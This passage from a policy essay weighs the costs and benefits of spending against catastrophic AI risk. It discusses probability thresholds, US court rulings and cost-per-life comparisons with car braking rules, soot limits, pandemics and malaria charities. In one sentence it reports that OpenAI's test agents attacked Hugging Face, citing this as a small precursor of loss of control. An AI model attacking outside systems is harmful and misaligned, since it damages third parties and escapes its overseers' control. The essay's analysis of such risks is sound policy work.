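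The same thing can happen with laws. Suppose the AI risk is 1% over the decade and each of a hundred policies removes 0.5% of whatever risk remains. The first policy lowers the risk by 1 in 20,000 and the later ones by slightly less, so an agency that applied Buffon's threshold to each policy separately would adopt none of them. Together, though, they remove 39% of the risk. That reduction is worth about $2.5 trillion on the cautious inputs used earlier, and the policies cost $100 billion at $1 billion each.

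Kosonen considers having each person ask whether the group has a real chance of making a difference. Oddly, what you should do can then depend on the choices of distant strangers you can't affect. This is less odd for a government, which decides on all its own programmes. But there must also be a limit on which projects can be grouped together. Otherwise, an agency could get a useless alien-defence project past the probability threshold by grouping it with vaccines.

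The period over which a risk is measured also matters. A 1% risk over a century is only about 1 in 5 billion in any given minute, so an official could make almost any danger look negligible by choosing a short enough period.

A government that wants a threshold should therefore apply it to the probability of the catastrophe over a fixed period, not to the risk reduction from each policy. Once a threat is above the threshold, the government can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide which policies are worth their cost.

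Even then the rule can give bad advice. Suppose a threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, which is above Condorcet's threshold. If next year's research is equally likely to rule the threat out or double the estimate, the current estimate stays the same. But suppose an official learns that a court has a 50% chance of striking down the only useful policy. This halves the policy's chance of preventing the catastrophe, which may then fall below the threshold. If she applies the threshold to that chance, she may refuse to pay for drafting a law that she would fund once the court approved it. Kosonen shows that a clever trader can lead people who follow such rules through a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either gives nearly fanatical advice or leads to circular preferences.

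### What American courts have allowed

American agencies already treat some small risks as zero. Phillips-Robins reports that the Supreme Court has, in some circumstances, let them do this with small and uncertain risks of disaster. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation. The Commission had acknowledged that the assumption was uncertain and had deliberately overestimated some other releases.

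In a 1980 case about benzene, a plurality of the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to find a significant risk before regulating. The plurality considered a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant.

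Those figures are risks to one person, but negligible risks to many people can add up to a serious risk that someone will be harmed. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air at a packed celebration. Each person is very unlikely to be hit, but the bullet will probably hit somebody.

Courts don't always let agencies ignore tiny risks. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court stopped the Food and Drug Administration from approving a dye with an estimated cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion, because Congress had banned all colour additives that cause cancer. An AI law could likewise say which risks an agency may ignore. Phillips-Robins says some agencies dismiss catastrophic risks merely because they fall below an arbitrary threshold, and he recommends against doing so.

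### A thousand threats

Suppose a thousand campaigns each warn of a different, unrelated catastrophe and ask for $1 billion. No single request seems outrageous, but granting them all would cost $1 trillion, or about $3,000 per American.

An official who follows expected value doesn't have to fund a policy against every threat, because the probabilities of the individual threats have to be consistent with the probability for the whole list. On the cautious inputs, a $1 billion policy that removes 1% of a threat repays its cost only if the threat has at least a 1 in 6,500 chance of causing a global catastrophe over the decade. If all thousand threats were that likely, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 14%. If the official thinks that chance is nearer 0.1%, at most six of the threats can be likely enough to justify such a policy. If the 0.1% is spread evenly, each threat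 has a 1 in a million chance, which is too low for any $1 billion policy to repay its cost.

The campaigns can exploit an official who judges each threat separately and, to be safe, gives each one a small round probability such as 1 in 1,000. If she does this for 1,000 threats, her estimates add up to one expected global catastrophe this decade. She can avoid this by first estimating the total risk and then dividing it among the threats, but she still needs evidence to decide which threats should get the largest shares.

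### The best-looking proposal

Choosing the proposal with the highest estimate is also risky, even if the analysts are honest. Suppose 100 proposals cost $1 billion each, and each would bring $0.5 billion in benefits, so none is worth funding. Analysts estimate the benefits correctly on average, but with a standard deviation of $1 billion, so about a third of their estimates are off by more than $1 billion.

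The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations. The best-looking proposal therefore appears to be worth about $3 billion ($0.5 billion plus an error of $2.5 billion), six times its real value. About 31 of the 100 proposals will appear to repay their cost.

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what similar proposals usually achieve, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the true benefits of proposals have an average of $0.5 billion and a standard deviation of $0.5 billion. The estimate should then get a weight of 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²), or 20%. An estimate of $3 billion shrinks to $0.5 billion plus 20% of the extra $2.5 billion, or $1 billion in total, which only just covers the cost.

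Phillips-Robins applies this reasoning to extreme claims. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. On some models, the expected value falls as the claimed benefit rises. According to *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on philanthropy, suggests starting from a belief that the value of one's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value and the error in each claim both follow bell curves, and the error's standard deviation equals the claimed value, then a claim of 1 shrinks to an expected value of 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

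The post objects that this is backwards because it chooses beliefs to avoid an awkward decision. Karnofsky replies that the starting belief comes from experience of life. But experience of ordinary projects can be a bad guide to extreme ones. Phillips-Robins notes that if monthly changes in American share prices had followed a bell curve since 1871, the largest rise would have been about 16%, but it was 50.3%. Extreme pandemics are also far more common than a bell curve implies, so an official who judged pandemic preparation by the usual results of health programmes would have undervalued it. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to support any calculation that relies on a tiny probability with an argument in plain words.

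### What sets AI apart from an alien invasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether you would believe them if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. You would ask for evidence, even if they had a very good record of predicting elections. A stated probability is not evidence, so a government should ask for more than that before it spends money.

Policymakers should first ask how the harm would come about and where the policy would interrupt it. Without a mechanism, there is no reason to expect the policy to lower the risk instead of raising it. For example, a $1 billion transmitter that broadcast friendly greetings into space might placate hostile aliens or show them where we live. Incident reporting for AI could fail at any of several steps, but people can examine and debate each one.

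Someone with a good story can supply a mechanism, as the stranger in the pub did, so the government should also look for precursors, events that would be more likely if the danger were real. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, they did on a small scale something that people worried about loss of control had predicted. The attack supports one part of the mechanism.

The third thing to look for is disagreement among people who understand the subject about whether the probability is tiny. Astronomers agree that the chance of a large asteroid strike is tiny, but AI researchers and experienced forecasters disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is that unlikely. The disagreement should count only if the dissenters have reasons of their own, because otherwise a campaign could create a dispute by hiring a few experts.

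| Threat | Mechanism a policy could interrupt | Precursors | Informed dispute about whether the probability is tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien invasion this decade | None known | None | No |
| The disease described in the pub | Yes, if the stranger is honest | None | No, he is the only source |
| Asteroid over 10 kilometres wide | Yes | Many smaller impacts | No |
| Loss of control of AI | Yes, but partly untested | Some, on a small scale | Yes |

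If a threat passes all three tests, it is worth doing a full cost-benefit calculation, though a particular policy may still fail it. Whether a threat passes can also change with new evidence. For example, if astronomers saw a spacecraft slowing down near Jupiter, a government would have good reason to start preparing for aliens, even at a cost of a billion dollars.

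## How do these policies compare with other public spending?

A policy can pass a full cost-benefit calculation and still be a poor use of public money. Suppose a reporting office costs $1 billion and brings $1.2 billion in expected benefits. The office is worth funding unless the government can afford only one programme and spending the same money on safer roads would bring $5 billion in benefits. To rank programmes that save lives, analysts often divide the cost of each by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent.

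### What the AI policy pays for each life

A global catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill about 183 million Americans, five-ninths of the US population. If a $1 billion AI policy lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 in a million, it prevents 183 American deaths on average, at a cost of $5.5 million each. It also prevents about 4,800 deaths in other countries, which brings the cost down to $200,000 per death prevented if those deaths are counted too. If the policy lowers the chance by only 1 in 10 million, both costs are ten times as high.

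Without discounting future lives, the policy costs $5.5 million per American life saved, which is below the lowest official value of a statistical life, $7 million. The earlier calculation required a risk reduction of 1.5 in a million because it discounted lives saved in ten years by about half. With that discount, the cost rises to $10.7 million per life, above the $7 million threshold. Undiscounted figures can therefore understate the AI policy's cost per life saved by up to a factor of two.

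### What other programmes pay

**Road safety.** In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to fit new cars and light trucks with automatic brakes that respond to vehicles and pedestrians ahead. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the rule will cost $354 million and prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries each year. If injuries count as fractions of a death, the rule will cost between $550,000 and $680,000 per life saved.

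The automatic braking rule is cheap because most cars need only better software. By 2022, carmakers had already put some form of automatic braking in about 90% of new light vehicles, mostly under a voluntary agreement. The rule is still useful because that agreement covered only speeds below 25 miles an hour, and the vast majority of deaths happen at higher speeds. A law that tightened the safety plans AI developers already publish could be cheap and useful for similar reasons.

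**Cleaner air.** Also in 2024, the EPA lowered the limit on fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. EPA (2024) put the cost at $590 million in 2032 and the benefits at $22 billion to $46 billion. EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024) estimates that the limit will prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths that year, at a cost of at least $131,000 each. Nobody can identify the people the limit saves, so researchers infer the number from the link between pollution and death rates.

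**Pandemic preparedness.** Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year. COVID-19 has killed more than 1.2 million Americans. If the measures lowered the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they would save an average of 2,400 American lives a year, at $12.5 million per life.

That looks expensive, but it counts only deaths. The estimate that COVID-19 cost the country $16 trillion assumed 625,000 deaths, which account for only $4.4 trillion at $7 million each. Cost per life is a poor measure for programmes that also prevent much other damage.

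Chevalier roughly estimated that past US spending on asteroids cost $0.75 million per American life saved. Kosonen's figures imply that finding the last asteroids over 10 kilometres wide would cost about $11 billion per American life saved. Both could be right, because there is little risk from the largest asteroids left for another search to reduce.

The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress gave $300 million for 2026 to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids near Earth. This was $33.7 million more than the White House had requested. The increase alone exceeds the $22 million that California expected to spend on SB 53 over ten years.

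**Counterterrorism.** Agencies can count the attacks that happened, but not the ones they deterred. A hypothetical programme costing $10 billion a year would have to prevent about 1,430 deaths a year to save lives at $7 million each. That is roughly one attack on the scale of September 11, 2001, every two years. Officials would have to judge whether the programme prevented that many deaths, much as they have to judge the effect of an AI policy.

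GiveWell looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. The four health charities in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* provide malaria medicine, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and cash for parents who have their babies vaccinated. They save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. GiveWell rates the evidence as "exceptionally strong" for three of them and "very strong" for vitamin A, where results vary more between studies.

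### The ranking

The table leaves out counterterrorism because any price for it would be made up. The agencies used dollars from different years, but this matters little because the prices differ by factors of thousands.

| Programme | Budget | Risk | Cost per American life | Cost per life anywhere | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, reduction of 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | Global AI catastrophe | $0.55 million | $20,000 | Judgement |
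| AI policy, 1 in a million | $1 billion | Global AI catastrophe | $5.5 million | $200,000 | Judgement |
| AI policy, 1 in 10 million | $1 billion | Global AI catastrophe | $55 million | $2 million | Judgement |
| Automatic brakes | $354 million a year | Road crashes, about 43,000 deaths in 2022 | $0.55–0.68 million | The same | Crash records and track tests |
| Soot limit | $590 million in 2032 | Illness from polluted air | $131,000 or more | The same | Statistical studies |
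| Pandemic measures | $30 billion a year | Pandemics like COVID-19, about 1% a year | $12.5 million | Lower | Past pandemics for the risk, judgement for the effect |
| Last large asteroids | Up to $1.2 billion | 1 in 150 million over a century | $11 billion | $450 million | Astronomy for the risk, an assumption for the effect |
| Health charities | $124 million in 2025 | Malaria, vitamin A deficiency, missed vaccinations | Almost no Americans saved | $3,500–5,500 | Many trials |

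If only Americans count, the AI policy is about as cost-effective as automatic brakes if it reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, and about a tenth as cost-effective if it reduces the risk by 1 in a million. If everyone counts equally, it is more cost-effective than the brakes even at 1 in a million, but less cost-effective than the health charities in all three rows. The ranking depends on a moral choice about how much foreigners count and on a risk reduction that nobody has measured.

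Shulman and Thornley claim that their whole package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental regulations. On their cautious inputs, it costs $400 billion and saves 181,500 Americans. That is $2.2 million per life without discounting, at least three times the figure for the braking rule. With the 0.5-point reduction they prefer, the cost per life falls to $0.44 million, which is lower than the braking rule's but still higher than the soot limit's. Their claim may hold for other regulations, since these two are unusually good value. By the agencies' own estimates, each brings benefits at least 17 times its cost.

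### Would mosquito nets be a better buy?

Safety spending that reduces the catastrophic risk by 1 in a million costs $200,000 per life saved, 40 times the roughly $5,000 it costs GiveWell's charities to save one. One objection to Jones's case for safety spending is based on a ratio of 2,000, which comes from comparing that $5,000 with the $10 million at which he values a life. But the $10 million is the most that saving a life is worth to the person concerned, so this ratio compares a value with a cost.

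At $5,000 per life, $1 billion given to the charities would almost certainly save 200,000 people, whereas a $1 billion AI policy would almost certainly save nobody. To save as many on average, the AI policy would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 25,000. That is 0.4% of a 1% risk, 4% of a 0.1% risk, or 40% of a 1 in 10,000 risk. For someone who counts all lives equally, the objection defeats many $1 billion AI policies unless the risk is high. Cheaper measures do better. California's, at $22 million, would match the charities if it lowered the probability by about 1 in 1.1 million, leaving out developers' costs.

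The charities could not keep saving lives at that price if they received unlimited money. GiveWell funds the best opportunities first and expects later money to achieve less. It directed around $124 million to the four charities in 2025, so $1 billion would be about eight times as much. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, also recently raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. If the price doubled to $10,000 per life, the AI policy would have to lower the risk by only 1 in 50,000 to match the charities.

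The comparison is different for a government that spends money to protect its own citizens, because mosquito nets in Nigeria save almost no Americans. At a risk reduction of 1 in a million, $1 billion spent on AI policy saves 183 Americans and 4,817 foreigners, while the same sum spent on nets saves 200,000 foreigners. The two are equally good if the government values each foreigner's life at about 1/1,070 of an American's. If it gives foreigners more weight than that, nets are the better use of the money.

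But by the same reasoning, the government should buy malaria nets before requiring automatic brakes, if it values a foreigner's life at more than about 1/110 of an American's. The objection supports moving money to foreign aid from nearly all domestic safety programmes, not just AI policy. It applies in full to an aid agency or a private donor choosing between malaria and AI, but it has little force for an official who must choose between AI testing and highway barriers.

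### A good average can hide a bad part

Programmes usually fund their most cost-effective work first, so the average cost of saving a life is lower than the cost of saving the next one. GiveWell (2021) gives an imaginary example in which a charity spends $1 million on nets where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It then spends $2 million where malaria is less common and saves 250, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but anyone who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life.

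Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, raised this problem in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post of their chapter. With cautious inputs, the package as a whole only just passes a cost-benefit test, so if its parts differ much in value, some of them must fail. He expected a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis to fund something notably smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first $100 billion spent on the package brings $500 billion of its $646 billion in benefits. The other $300 billion then brings only $146 billion. The whole package has a net benefit of $246 billion, but the net benefit would be $400 billion if the government stopped after the first $100 billion.

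A likely candidate for trimming in the real package is its national network for finding pathogens in water, which would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, or about $122 billion over the decade. Fist and colleagues' early-warning system would cost $0.8 billion over the same period. The two would not do the same job, but once the cheaper system exists, the network's cost should be weighed only against what it would add.

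Ord also pointed out that the calculation supports these policies much less strongly outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and by his estimate its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the benefits to Britain are about 25 times smaller. With the cautious inputs, a $1 billion AI policy would be worth its cost to Britain alone only if it lowered the risk by at least about 1 in 26,000, compared with 1 in 650,000 for the United States.

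His last complaint was that officials usually disapprove of letting speculative estimates decide a large budget. He added that a package that only just passes a cost-benefit test would not be a high priority when government attention and capacity are scarce.

Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis should deal with the separate parts, but replied that the inputs were deliberately harsh. For example, he and Shulman had rounded the cost up from $319.6 billion to $400 billion and left out smaller disasters. With more reasonable inputs, he thought, each part would plausibly pass. Thornley also suggested that countries too small to act alone could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when both sides would gain. Thornley agreed but took some hope from Sunstein's account of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone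 layer. The United States had reason to cut those chemicals even if it acted alone, and more reason if others joined.

Thornley wrote of the guesswork that an unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. He also drafted a paragraph with less cautious figures, and the chapter now gives a benefit-cost ratio above 20. A higher average ratio makes any given part more likely to pass a cost-benefit test, but it can't show that every part does.

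Governments often tolerate low-cost policies that fail a cost-benefit test. Ord gave the example of a $10 million safety policy that saves a tenth of a life on average, which works out at $100 million per life saved. He wouldn't generally favour such policies, but he wouldn't call them undemocratic, and Thornley agreed. This tolerance makes a cheap AI policy easier to pass than it would be under a strict test, but it isn't a reason to favour a wasteful one.

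### When do policies compete?

Two policies compete when they need the same scarce resource, which may or may not be money. If Congress fixes the total for science grants, a grant for AI safety displaces other research. If it borrows the money or raises taxes, other people bear the cost. A public grant can also free private money for other uses. GiveWell calls this "funging" when a donation to one charity lets other donors move their money to another. If the government took over a safety project that a foundation was funding, the foundation might buy malaria nets instead.

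Skilled staff can be scarcer than money. By some counts, barely 50 people work on technology for verifying AI agreements. If five of them left to read incident reports for a government office, the field would lose a tenth of its workforce.

Legislators and regulators have limited time too. Congress ordered the braking rule in November 2021, NHTSA finished it in 2024, and most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. If work on an AI law delayed a rule like this by six months, about 181 more people would die on the roads. That would offset almost all the American lives that a $1 billion AI policy would save on average if it reduced the risk by 1 in a million. The two efforts are unlikely to compete for time if a highway agency and an AI office with separate staff handle them. They are more likely to compete in a legislature that will pass only one technology bill this year, or when the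 public is following only one danger. Ord doubted that cost-benefit arguments attract much attention, because they have some influence on civil servants but bore or repel many voters.

A mandate on companies, such as a reporting law, uses no public money beyond the cost of writing and enforcing it, and repealing it would not free any money for nets or barriers. The costs to firms still count, but the companies and their customers would otherwise have decided how to use that money. A federal mandate can still displace other regulations. Under the ten-for-one order on regulations, the true cost of an AI rule could include the lost benefits of the rules repealed to make way for it.

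### How much more is a measured benefit worth?

An official might reasonably prefer the braking rule to an AI policy that is expected to save the same number of lives, because engineers can test brakes. But few estimates of benefits rest on measurement alone. GiveWell writes that its own estimates are "often highly uncertain", and it rounds them up to the nearest $500. It also pays for surveys that check whether programmes work. It doesn't estimate how many lives the surveys save, but funds them because they help it make better decisions. A government could fund incident reporting for the same reason.

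Leaving out uncertain benefits can badly distort a decision. ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026) reports that the EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air, including those from reducing fine particles (soot). If officials treat the missing value as zero, the soot limit looks like a loss of $590 million. Yet the limit would fail a cost-benefit test only if the true benefit were at least 37 times smaller than the EPA's lowest estimate.

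Congress can also bar an agency from weighing costs. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) explains that a federal appeals court upheld the limit in June 2026 and confirmed that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets or revises such a standard. The court also held that the EPA need not review all the science before revising a standard early, because a full review would stop it from responding promptly to new findings. An AI law could give an agency similar freedom to act on new evidence. Forbidding the agency to consider costs would be much riskier, because AI rules range from requiring a few forms to halting development.

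The advantage of measurement is that a government can stop paying for a programme that fails. Suppose two programmes each cost $100 million a year for ten years, and each has an even chance of saving 200 lives a year or none. Over the ten years, each saves an average of 1,000 lives for $1 billion. If one year is enough to show whether the first programme works, the government can cancel it if it doesn't, and the average cost falls to $550 million for the same 1,000 lives. The second programme, whose results nobody can see, would have to save about 1.8 times as many lives to match the first programme's cost per life saved.

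In this example, a measured benefit should get a little less than twice the weight of an estimated one. An AI reporting office could get part of that extra weight. Although nobody will see the catastrophe it prevents, a legislature can check whether any developer has fixed a fault because of its warnings, and can close the office after two years if none has.
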